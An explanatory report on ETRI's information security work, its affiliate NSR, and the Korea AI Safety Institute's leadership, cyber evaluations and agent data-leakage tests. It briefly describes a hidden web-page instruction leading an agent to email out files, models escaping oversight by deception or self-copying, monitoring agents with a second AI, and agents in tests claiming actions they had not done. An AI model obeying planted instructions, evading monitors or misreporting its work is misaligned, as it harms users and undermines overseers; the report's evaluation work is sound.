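# ETRI's information security research and the Korea AI Safety Institute

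## What security research does ETRI do, and how are the two institutes attached to it?

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a state-funded research institute in Daejeon, South Korea. It grew out of three institutes that the government set up in late December 1976 for telecommunications, electronics and electrical equipment, and it took its present English name in 1985. It is best known for the digital telephone exchange that brought a phone line to every household in the 1980s, for memory chips, and for CDMA, a mobile phone technology that South Korea commercialised in 1996. ETRI had 2,025 staff in 2016, about half of them with doctorates, and a budget of roughly 650 billion won, according to its 40-year history, *한국전자통신연구원 40년사*.

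Two institutes are attached to ETRI. The National Security Research Institute (NSR), an information security laboratory, dates from 2000. The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened on 27 November 2024 to evaluate and study the risks of AI, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, came from a university department of information security. These links to security research suggest that Korea AISI might treat AI safety as a branch of computer security. Whether it does depends partly on what the older security work covered and how closely each institute is tied to ETRI.

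Information security is the protection of data and computer systems against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. It nearly always involves an opponent. AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems from any cause, such as technical failure, misuse or loss of human control. A medical chatbot that gets a dose wrong is a safety problem with no attacker. If somebody hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) reads the page and emails out its owner's files, that is a safety problem caused by an attacker. It belongs to AI security, the part of AI safety that deals with attacks on AI systems and attacks that people carry out with them.

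### Security research since the late 1990s

ETRI took up security research late, some twenty years after its founding. Its 35-year history, *한국전자통신연구원 35년사* (2012), dates the start to the end of the 1990s, when online shopping and internet banking were arriving in South Korea, and its 40-year history agrees. Neither account of how the work began names a first cryptography group or gives a founding date for one.

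The first product was a system for managing digital certificates, which are used to confirm a person's identity when they sign a transaction online. ETRI used it to build certification systems for two central bodies in Korean finance: the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute, which clears payments between banks, and the securities industry's computing company. This early work dealt with trust between strangers on a network more than with espionage or war.

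At two in the afternoon on 25 January 2003, internet connections failed across South Korea because the SQL Slammer worm, a small self-copying program, had multiplied until it overloaded the networks. The worm spread worldwide, but South Korea was hit unusually hard. According to ETRI, the outage was blamed at the time on telecoms companies' poor security policies, weak government supervision and a general lack of awareness. Until 2006 the institute worked on a high-performance network protection system, one of its five large national projects, to replace the mostly foreign technology the country used to detect and block intrusions. Another intrusion-prevention technology followed in 2007, which ETRI presented as a way to stop a repeat of the 2003 outage at its source.

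The list grew quickly after that, and by 2010 it included face and iris recognition, chips to protect mobile devices, and a system for tracing attacks that flood a server with traffic. Many entries are labeled "world's first", a claim that warrants some caution because the source is an anniversary volume. A named recipient or an outside standard is better evidence. For example, in 2013 ETRI developed a digital signature that lets users prove they are entitled to something without revealing their identity, and ETRI reports that the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in a standard that year.

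Three projects from the 40-year history show in more detail what this research was like.

The earliest concerns bank cards. The chip in a card holds a secret key, and the chip can give the key away even when the mathematics protecting it is perfectly sound. As it computes, it draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, and both vary slightly with the data it is handling. An attacker can record many runs, guess a small piece of the key, check whether the guess would explain the variation, and move on to the next piece. This is a side-channel attack. In 2009 ETRI began to develop a method for testing whether a device keeps its key safe under such an attack, and in 2013 it transferred the method to the same clearing institute that had taken its certificate system. The clearing institute went on to use it in the security tests for cash cards. (This is the project that most resembles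 what an evaluation body does: somebody attacks a product in a laboratory, on purpose, to find out whether it holds.)

Computers control the valves and switches in gas, electricity, oil and water plants, and according to ETRI hardly anyone was monitoring those computers for intrusions. IndusCAP-Gate, a software firewall from 2013, automatically detects any access that departs from a plant's normal commands and communications, and blocks it with several layers of filters. This is a sensible approach for machines that receive the same few commands all day, since the defender does not have to know the attack in advance. ETRI also built a firewall for Modbus and DNP3, two protocols that industrial controllers use to communicate. It is the size of a television set-top box and inspects each packet for abnormal patterns. ETRI says IndusCAP-Gate has contributed considerably to protecting infrastructure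 but names no plant that installed it, so it is hard to judge how widely it was used.

The third project, Safe Wi-Fi, brought ETRI closer to the state. Government offices had avoided Wi-Fi because they did not trust its security, and ETRI developed a hardened version. Safe Wi-Fi completed a security review under the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's intelligence agency, in October 2014, and civil servants then used it for mobile working. A year later ETRI added a system to detect cloned access points, which imitate real ones to trick users into connecting. Every access point introduces small peculiarities when it turns digital signals into radio waves, and the system measures these to identify the fakes.

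In all three cases, the engineers could state what correct behaviour was: the key stays in the chip, the valve responds only to its usual commands, and the access point is genuine. Nobody can write such a short specification for an AI model that answers open-ended questions from the public, which is one reason to doubt that skill in this kind of work carries over unchanged to testing such a model.

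Security has never been central to how ETRI presents itself, though the institute's histories gave it more prominence for a while. No chapter heading in the table of contents of the 30-year history, *한국전자통신연구원 30년사*, mentions it. The 35-year history opens with eleven success stories, one of them about security, and the 40-year history gives it a section alongside telecommunications and broadcasting. But the milestones in ETRI's *History Overview*, a page for the institute's fiftieth anniversary, run from the telephone exchange to 6G satellite links and include neither an information security project nor NSR.

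Security's place on the organisation chart changed in a similar way. In the reorganisation of about 2013, when the government had made software a national priority, ETRI gathered its scattered software and content groups into one laboratory and placed a Cyber Security Research Division inside it, one level below the top. Today, none of the laboratories on ETRI's English organisation page has security in its name. That page may be out of date, since 박 (2026), in *[인사]한국전자통신연구원(ETRI)*, a notice of appointments from July, lists heads for a Physical AI laboratory and others that the page lacks. No laboratory in the notice has security in its name either. The work continues, and in the description of its Artificial Intelligence Research Laboratory, ETRI names cyber security, together with AI supercomputing, as the basis of computing systems that it wants to see in national infrastructure.

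AI is also a priority for ETRI's leadership. In September 2026, the institute's president, Park Se-woong, announced that it would stop depending on government-commissioned research and concentrate on what the country needs, with AI and digital transformation as its two main lines of work (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*).

### The National Security Research Institute

NSR is separate from all these divisions. According to *History*, ETRI's official timeline, it was founded in January 2000 as an affiliate of ETRI. Later entries, such as one for July 2008, list a single affiliated institute separately from the laboratories. NSR's English name is a little misleading because the Korean name uses *boan*, which means keeping information and systems secure, rather than *anbo*, which means national security in the military and diplomatic sense. "Institute for national security technology"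 would be a closer translation.

In its recruitment notice *2026년 국가보안기술연구소 3차 정규직 공개채용* (2026), NSR describes its mission as research to prevent leaks of state secrets and strengthen the nation's safety. Three of the advertised posts are in software and involve analysing the built-in software of devices to learn how it works and where it is weak, examining the component on which a device's chain of trust depends, and looking for vulnerabilities in security products. Two AI posts cover work that counts as AI security under the definitions above: using AI for attack and defence, securing AI models themselves, and analysing threats from people who misuse AI. Applicants may come from mathematics and cryptography as well as computer science.

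The notice names no clients, but NSR's mission of guarding state secrets implies that the government is the main one. NSR also has ties to defence through its new director's career and advisory work. On 12 November 2026 ETRI named Lim Jeong-seok director for three years from 15 November. Lim joined the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons research body, in 1989, moved to NSR in 2000, the year it was founded, and rose to head its security systems division. *ETRI, 국가보안기술연구소장에 임정석 책임연구원* (안, 2026) adds that Lim has sat on the defence ministry's committee for research and development and served as a vice-president of the Korean learned society for information security. These ties do not show which military systems, if any, NSR has built or tested.

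The appointment also shows that NSR is still affiliated with ETRI. ETRI chose the director, and Park was to present the letter of appointment on 16 November. 안 describes NSR as both an ETRI affiliate and a government-funded institute under the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which oversees such institutes.

An affiliated institute can later become independent or be absorbed by its parent. ETRI's telecommunications ancestor began in December 1976 as an affiliate of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology and became independent within a year. A software institute became an ETRI affiliate in 1996, and ETRI absorbed it in 1998. As of November 2026, NSR had remained an affiliate for nearly 27 years, and no proposal to make it independent had taken effect.

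### The Korea AI Safety Institute

Korea AISI, by contrast, grew out of an international AI summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union agreed there to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to link the public institutes working on it. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan already had such institutes. South Korea promised to set one up, and placed it inside ETRI instead of creating a separate agency. The institute opened six months after the summit in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul and more than a hundred kilometres from ETRI's main campus.

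The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, on 26 December 2024, a month after the AI Safety Institute opened. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the institute operated for almost fourteen months without this legal basis. Article 12 now allows the Minister of Science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute but does not require it.

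The same article defines AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from the risks of AI and society keeps a basis for trusting it. The definition does not mention attackers. The institute's tasks are similarly broad. It is to analyse risks, study policy, work out evaluation criteria and methods, contribute to technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safety obligations that the Act places on developers of very large AI systems. Work on attacks fits under several of these tasks, but the law does not list it separately. If security turns out to be a large part of the institute's work, the statute will not explain why. The reason might be the people in charge or the risks themselves.

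ETRI's organisation page lists Korea AISI in the same column as its research laboratories, directly after the one for ICT strategy, and does not list NSR. In this sense Korea AISI is a unit of ETRI, while NSR is a separate institution with its own place under the research council. Legally, however, Korea AISI is closer to a ministry than NSR is, because Article 12 gives the minister the power to operate it.

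The two institutes also differ in how their heads are appointed and how they are funded. ETRI selects the head of NSR, and ETRI's president presents the letter of appointment. Article 12 sets no procedure for choosing the director of Korea AISI, so the statute does not specify how much say ETRI and the ministry each have. Both institutes are publicly funded. NSR receives its money as a government-funded institute, while the Act allows the government to cover Korea AISI's costs directly, within the limits of the budget.

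NSR has no authority over Korea AISI, although the two share a parent and a president, Park. An engineer from one of ETRI's own security groups could presumably join Korea AISI by internal transfer, while an engineer from NSR would have to change institutions. The NSR engineer might also bring knowledge of classified work that an institute with foreign partners cannot easily use.

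## How does Kim Myung-joo describe AI safety, and how much of that comes from security?

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced Kim Myung-joo's appointment as director of Korea AISI on 12 November 2024, about two weeks before the opening ceremony. He has been its only director, and his term ends on 11 November 2027. Kim earned all his degrees, including his doctorate, in computer science and engineering at Seoul National University, and he came to the institute from the information security department of Seoul Women's University. His career gives only moderate support for reading his views on AI as those of a security specialist.

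### Two official portraits

Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, a page on the institute's website, describes Kim as a "security expert" with more than thirty years of experience in security and digital ethics. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024), the ministry instead presented him as an expert in AI ethics and reliability, and information security came up only as the name of his department. The headline of MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) has the same emphasis as the ministry.

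Since 2019 Kim has led a research centre called RAISE, which on the institute's site stands for "Right AI with Security & Ethics". The ministry's profile of him calls it the Right AI Research Center. The difference probably means little, since the centre's Korean name does not mention security either.

His other posts mostly concern ethics. He helped set up the Korea Society of Internet Ethics in 2012 and later led it, chaired the AI Ethics Policy Forum, and heads the International Association of Artificial Intelligence and Ethics. He also introduced the Seoul PACT (publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency), which the institute describes as South Korea's first declaration on AI ethics. Neither portrait credits him with a particular piece of security research, such as a cipher or a way of detecting intrusions, although the two bodies behind them had the most reason to advertise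 such work. He may well have done some.

The little evidence on how Kim was selected suggests that his knowledge of security was not the reason. In June 2024, five months before the appointment, ETRI's then president, Bang Seung-chan, told a press conference that Ha Jung-woo was a candidate. Ha ran the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, and was known for building AI rather than for computer security. Bang talked about the post's money and prestige. The government had just allowed research institutes to spend their technology royalties on salaries, ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, and Bang thought even top talents would covet the post, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*.

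ETRI's president mentioned Ha for the job at a press conference, which suggests that a background in security was not required. That is weak evidence of the selection criteria, though, and they may have changed by November. By late June 2025, President Lee Jae Myung had instead made Ha senior secretary for AI (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*).

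### The founding list of risks

At its opening the institute divided the risks of AI into three groups. The Asia Business Daily gave examples for each:

- technical limits: malfunctions, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and bias
- loss of control: AI that copies itself, AI weapon systems and superintelligence
- human misuse: harmful information, hacking and deepfakes

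Misuse is the only group that involves an opponent, and hacking is one of nine examples. Speaking to reporters that day, Kim singled out deepfakes, for which the government had already set aside money, and watermarks and labels that identify AI-made pictures or text.

The list also seems to predate his appointment. In June 2024, when Bang was still looking for a director, the plan for the institute already listed hallucinations, misuse and the dangers of growing autonomy. These are the same three groups in different words, so the list is poor evidence of how Kim himself thinks.

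*AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper on definitions from the institute's first weeks, gives security a fairly small role. 유, 노 and 조 wrote it; two of them worked at Korea AISI and the third at a software policy institute. The paper compares the terms that international bodies use and defines AI safety in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is technical and covers fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. The broad sense adds misuse, harm to users and society, and the developer's responsibility for that harm. For AI security, the paper cites an international scientific report of May 2024, which limits the term to protecting AI systems from interference, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). A criminal's use of a chatbot to write malicious code would count as misuse in this scheme, and the paper does not call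 it a security problem. The paper's vocabulary comes largely from standards for trustworthy AI.

At the institute's opening, Kim said it would help South Korean companies reduce risks that hold them back abroad "rather than working as a regulatory body", as translated in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). He had just discussed with European officials how South Korean firms might obtain exemptions under Europe's AI rules. Two years later he still said that the institute does not permit or stop product releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide. Security reviews often carry more authority than this. For instance, ETRI's Safe Wi-Fi went through a review under the intelligence agency before civil servants used it.

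### The turn to security in 2025

Security became much more prominent in Kim's public statements in October 2025, when he told the news service MLex that the leading AI safety institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats from the underlying models and towards security risks from malicious use. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) presents this as a description of institutes around the world. The remark is therefore weak evidence of Kim's own programme, and even weaker evidence that his years in a security department shaped it.

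He had good reason to notice a shift, because two of the most important institutes had changed their names that year. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre also works on national security. 유 (2026), in *미 정부 AI 안전 수장, 오픈AI 이사회 합류…"정렬 없는 초지능은 인류 멸망"*, says the centre's Paul Christiano led national security evaluations of AI models.

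Kim told Yoo (2025), in *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*, that the US institute's new name reflected the Trump administration's wish to keep or strengthen American dominance. He did not welcome the change as a victory for security thinking, and he expected it to have little effect on cooperation between the institutes.

There was also some pressure within South Korea. On 28 March 2025, the country's Office of National Security brought together officials from seven government agencies to discuss security threats from AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). Even a director with no background in security would have heard it discussed often that year.

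Part of the turn also comes from a change in what "security" means. In the paper by 유 and colleagues, it meant protecting AI systems from attack, while in the October interview it referred to people using AI to do harm, which the institute had listed as misuse since the day it opened.

### Four rules for AI agents

The best source for comparing Kim's view of AI safety with computer security is an interview he gave on 19 November 2026, just before the institute's second anniversary (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He asks for four safeguards on AI agents, each of which resembles an established principle of computer security. The comparison is this report's, as Kim does not draw the parallels in the interview.

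Kim worries about an agent that has wider permissions than its user expects and moves from one task to the next without checking. He argues that people should decide in advance what information an agent can reach and what it can do. This very closely matches the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, to limit the damage from a fault or break-in. For example, an agent that books train tickets should not have access to its owner's medical files. 유 and colleagues reproduce an international standard's definition of security based on a similar idea, that people and products should have access to data appropriate to their level of authorisation.

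The second safeguard is human approval. Kim separates mistakes that are easy to fix from actions that are hard to undo, and he wants a person to confirm before an agent deletes an important file or spends money. His test is whether the damage can be repaired, which an engineer designing a chemical plant would also ask. This differs from the similar step of authorisation, in which a system checks whether somebody may do what they are asking to do. Authorisation normally depends on who is asking, so an agent working for the owner of a bank account may be allowed to empty it.

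Kim also wants a second AI to monitor AI agents, because people can't follow every step of an agent that moves between several programs. Security teams have long used software to watch networks for signs of intrusion, and ETRI's firewall for industrial plants is an example. But an agent, unlike a plant, has no short list of usual commands, so the second AI would have to judge whether an unfamiliar action made sense. Kim himself explains the idea through AI evaluation. He says developers already needed AI to assess a model's answers, and now they need it to monitor a model's actions.

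Finally, Kim wants logs of the instructions an agent received and the actions it took, to find out whether the user gave a bad instruction or the AI made a bad decision. Security investigators use similar logs, called audit trails, to reconstruct break-ins. Kim also wants a procedure for obtaining information when an accident abroad harms users in South Korea.

Kim argues for the four safeguards as protection against an agent's own mistakes. His examples are an agent that wrongly deletes something or makes a payment, and a bystander who suffers because of a job that someone else gave to an AI. All four would also be useful against an attacker, though Kim does not argue for them on those grounds. If a web page contained a hidden instruction, tight permissions could keep the user's files out of reach, and the logs would show where the instruction came from.

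He had made much the same case about AI weapons two months earlier, at a seminar on military AI. He said people must be able to halt an AI system or reduce its permissions, and that the emergency stop should work from outside the weapon and be part of the design from the beginning. 김 (2026), in *[현장] 김명주 AI안전연구소장 "국방 AI, 자율성 커질수록 '멈출 장치' 필요"*, also reports that he called for decision records modeled on aircraft flight recorders and for third-party safety checks. Kim did not consider a final human click enough, because a commander with seconds to decide may simply accept whatever the screen recommends. He justified his position on humanitarian principle. The account of his talk does not mention enemy hackers, an obvious worry for any army with AI weapons.

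### Ethics, the other institutes and the spread of agents

Kim could have drawn most of these proposals from the Seoul PACT without relying on computer security. The declaration's principle of controllability covers the emergency stop and human approval, and its principles of accountability and transparency justify keeping logs. The permission rule is the hardest to derive from the declaration alone, although limiting what a system may do is also a form of control.

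Kim's other concerns also fall mostly outside information security. In a lecture on 9 September 2026, he described a case in which people planning a shooting had consulted ChatGPT. This is misuse, but he traced the danger to flattery, because a chatbot that tries to satisfy its user can endanger someone else. He also described what he called AI psychosis, in which people mistake the AI's abilities for their own, treat it as a god, or become so attached that they decide nothing without it. *"몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까" 범죄 악용… 'AI의 그늘' 경계할때* (연, 2026) also records his doubts about letting AI grade university entrance exams.

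The institute also hopes to open a public portal as early as the beginning of 2027, where people can report harm from AI and either get information or be put in touch with the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous cases. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. Kim justifies these efforts by saying that a state that has decided to become an AI society owes its citizens somewhere to take their worries. These efforts fit his years of work on the social side effects of digital technology, but they are not clear evidence against a security influence, because security researchers also collect reports of flaws from outsiders and pass them to the manufacturer.

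The British and American changes explain Kim's October 2025 interview better than they explain his later views. In his September 2026 lecture he was still discussing fairness in exams, and he would have had little reason to dwell on bias if he had simply followed Britain. The report of the lecture cites a British grading system that had favoured pupils from private schools.

The spread of AI agents best explains the four safeguards, and Kim gives this explanation himself. He says AI has begun to act as well as answer, so its mistakes can reach people who never used it. The timing supports this explanation, because the technology had changed but his training had not between November 2024, when he talked to reporters about deepfakes and watermarks, and November 2026, when he talked about permissions and logs. His years in a security department may have made least privilege a familiar answer,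 but he doesn't credit that experience in the November interview or in the account of the military seminar.

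## Which security risks from AI does the institute test, and with what means?

Korea AISI's evaluators run AI models themselves to find out what harm the models could do, and much of this work is AI security. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, they check whether a model would help with a cyberattack or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around the developer's safeguards.

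The institute has three sections and a support office (Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*). The AI Safety Framework Section classifies risks, develops evaluation methods and carries out the tests. The AI Safety Research Section does fundamental research. The AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration Section studies policy and works with foreign institutes, and its duties include "response to AI risks in national security". The policy and diplomacy staff are therefore responsible for national security, rather than the testers. This makes sense if the job is mainly to brief ministries and exchange information with partners abroad, but the organisation chart includes no explanation.

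The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* also omits cyberattacks from its examples of risks that need to be managed at national level. It lists models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. These are only examples, and the evaluators do test for hacking, but it would be odd for a body that saw itself mainly as a security laboratory to leave hacking out.

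### How a cyber evaluation works

In January 2025 Kim gave an example of the danger, in which someone with no hacking skills uses an AI service to create malware (Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*). A cyber evaluation measures how much of an attack a model can carry out, under conditions where it can't hurt anyone.

The easier kind of test uses separate security puzzles. In each one, the model gets a small, deliberately flawed system and has to recover a hidden piece of text, which proves that it found the flaw. A computer can mark the answer, so evaluators can run many puzzles with little effort.

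Korea AISI took part in such a test with institutes and government offices from eight other members of an international network. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which the British institute led. The network ran two unnamed models on two public sets of puzzles. The models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts on the easier set, Intercode, and about 11% and 8% on the harder one, Cybench. The network mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and the scores are a poor guide to the danger from today's models, which are much stronger.

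One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt at each puzzle would have been misleading for more than half the set. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Raising the limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) beyond a million per puzzle helped very little. One model reached its limit on about 81% of the Cybench puzzles it failed, but doubling the limit barely improved its score.

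The tests had faults. In about half the Intercode runs that the network scanned, an agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Failures to reach the internet also appeared in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles. A model that fails because the test is broken looks safer than it is, and an evaluator who sees only the final score won't notice.

Puzzles also leave out most of what an attacker does. In his November 2026 interview, Kim said that evaluators now need to watch the whole process of a model finding a weakness, gaining access to a system and reaching a goal. Evaluators do this in a simulated network. For example, the British institute tested an OpenAI model before its release on a simulated company network with 32 stages. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), the model completed the attack in two out of ten attempts,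 and experts would need an estimated 20 hours to do the same.

This takes far more computing power than a puzzle because each run is long and evaluators have to repeat it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a model that succeeds one time in five, a single attempt misses the danger 80% of the time, while ten attempts miss it about 11% of the time. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since two successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Luck partly averages out over 79 puzzles, but with one long attack it can only average out over repeated runs.

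### What the institute has tested

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. Some tests covered offensive cyber abilities. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and what it had tested them for, without scores (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*).

Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, is the exception. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 (MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025)). The institute ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body. The result is mildly reassuring at best, because both foreign models were well over a year old by then, and a model can outscore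 weak rivals and still score badly.

Kim also credits the institute with evaluating the models in the ministry's programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build services. He also credits it with taking part in an assessment for the National Assembly before the parliament began using AI. He gives no results for either.

Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, and it largely did so until June 2026, when it decided to publish them gradually. He now plans to release as much as possible unless a model's company refuses, though some models may stay anonymous. 이 reports that people in the industry suspected the institute had been reluctant to show how far Korean models lagged behind those of the American companies. This is plausible, but the confidentiality policy predates most of the tests,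 so embarrassment over their results can't be the whole explanation.

When Money Today asked about the institute's record, the ministry replied that public bodies very rarely evaluate a commercial model and publish the results. It said Britain had done so only twice, jointly with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore and several others never had. This defence has some merit, since Korea did publish the Kakao results. But the American centre published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July 2026, including tests of cyberattack support and of ways around its safeguards.

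### Agents that leak data

The institute's most detailed published results concern AI agents that leak information. The network's exercise had already covered this risk, along with fraud, in a part that Singapore led. Each risk had 79 tasks, which participants translated from English into eight languages, including Korean. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained an attacker's hidden instruction. The leakage tasks also included innocent requests that were vague or unexpectedly risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

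Korea and Singapore then studied these innocent requests more closely. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office and customer-service tasks, six designed by each institute, none of which involved an attacker. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave a first summary in January. The full report followed in June and was effectively the first time Korea AISI had published detailed figures.

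In one of the Korean tasks, the agent passes a customer's request to two outside partners. One partner must not see the customer's name or payment method, and the other must not see the contract terms. The agent has to read the company's rules, check whether the customer has VIP status and write a different message to each partner. It can complete the task and still send a phone number to the wrong partner.

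Both institutes tested the same three unnamed models, but each built its own test environment. They ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs. For each task, it answered between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the work correctly and handled the data safely. The judge examined the agent's actions as well as its final answer, so it could detect a secret in an email that the agent never mentioned to the user.

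The institutes left out any safety question about a step the agent never reached, so that failing a task wouldn't count as good behaviour. For example, an agent that gives up before sending an email can't leak anything in it. The institutes also recorded how often this happened. In the Korean runs of the Korean tasks, they left out 19% of the safety questions for one model.

The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every correctness and safety criterion. Singapore's figures leave out 17 runs of the Korean tasks that hit a limit before finishing.

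| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The models did much better on individual criteria, meeting at least 80% of the safety ones in every column, but a single leaked password is enough to keep a run from being fully safe. In a Korean task where the agent sorted security flaws and wrote reports on them, all three models met at least 97% of the criteria for doing the work, but only a tenth of the runs were fully safe.

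On the same tasks, Model B had a perfect run 58% of the time in Singapore's environment and 35% of the time in Korea's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the tasks, models, judge and criteria. This gap is a reason for caution about the method, especially since Kim wants other countries to accept Korean evaluations so that companies needn't repeat them everywhere. Baek and colleagues also found that the AI judge sometimes misread a criterion and that agents sometimes claimed to have done things they had not done.

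Baek and colleagues studied leaks that occur without an attacker because most earlier research had concentrated on attacks. Such leaks fall outside AI security as defined above. They are still close to information security because several of the failures the researchers looked for, such as reading records that the task didn't require, breach the least-privilege principle behind Kim's first safeguard for agents.

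### Agreements with developers

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI. They will share methods, benchmarks and good practice for evaluating AI in high-risk fields, and exchange technical information to help develop tests suited to Korean language and society. 김 (2026), in *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대*, mentions national security as one of the fields into which powerful AI is spreading, but doesn't mention any specific work on cyberattacks. The two sides left the projects and timetable for later talks.

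The agreement may also help with a practical problem in the AI Basic Act. The law gives developers extra duties if the total computation used to train a model reaches 10^26 operations. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, points out that outsiders can't easily measure this, so the government needs the developers' cooperation. No model had reached the threshold when the article was published.

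Anthropic's agreement, signed a day later, deals much more directly with security. It covers AI's effect on cyberattack and defence, the risk of misuse in a Korean context, and red teaming of AI agents, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. The parties also plan to look for AI vulnerabilities in particular industries and to share information about cyber threats quickly, according to *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (박, 2026). But the strongest commitment on cyber risk is the science ministry's, because the ministry signed the agreement, and the institute's part is to work with Anthropic on evaluating models and agents.

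Neither agreement seems to have solved the problem of getting developers' permission to test their models, especially before release. In August the ministry confirmed that none of the 42 evaluations had taken place before a model's release. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models, and the ministry did not answer when Money Today asked whether it would introduce one. In the United States, five companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were taking part in pre-release tests, and the White House was discussing a plan to give government testers up to 30 days with the most powerful closed models.

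Kim says the institute helped assess AI before Kakao and the National Assembly used it. This is consistent with the ministry's figure if the models were already public and the institute was checking a new use of them. Such checks are worth doing, but they come too late to influence whether a developer releases a dangerous model.

In November Kim still described access to companies' models as an unsolved problem. He said companies don't let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate their models, and that it needs diplomacy and new rules as well as better skills. Limited access matters most for cyber risk, because once a model is public, attackers can start using it on the same day as the evaluators.

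### Six evaluators and five servers

In September 2026, the institute's evaluation office had seven people, with six to test models and one working on law and standards. The figures come from documents that the ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of parliament.

Lee's office put the number of comparable staff at 34 in the United States, which planned to have 80, and 31 in Japan, which planned to have 60 by the end of the year. Britain's institute had about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical. The comparison is a little unfair to South Korea because the American and Japanese totals may include people who do not test models. Even so, six people is very few for an office that covers hacking, biological risks and safeguards.

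The institute also had only five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, including two rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to test the largest models properly. Long cyberattack simulations would be among the first tests affected, since they need many repeated runs. The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, compared with about 23.2 billion in the United States and 121.6 billion in Britain.

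Kim did not dispute that the institute was behind. He told 김 that Britain led the world in evaluation and South Korea was building up its abilities to catch up. He also wants private companies to take over some of the testing, because tests for chemical weapons and for addictive chatbots require different experts. Lee wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. He argued that its place inside ETRI limited its recruitment and independence.

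Under the government's proposed budget for 2027, the science ministry would spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026, but not all of it is for the institute. The money has to cover red teaming, measures against deepfakes and work on ethics as well as safety evaluations. Spending on AI performance and infrastructure would more than double to 6.149 trillion won, 224 times the safety budget, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio is weak evidence of whether the safety budget is adequate, since chips are expensive and evaluators need far fewer of them than developers do. The institute's five servers are better evidence of a shortage.

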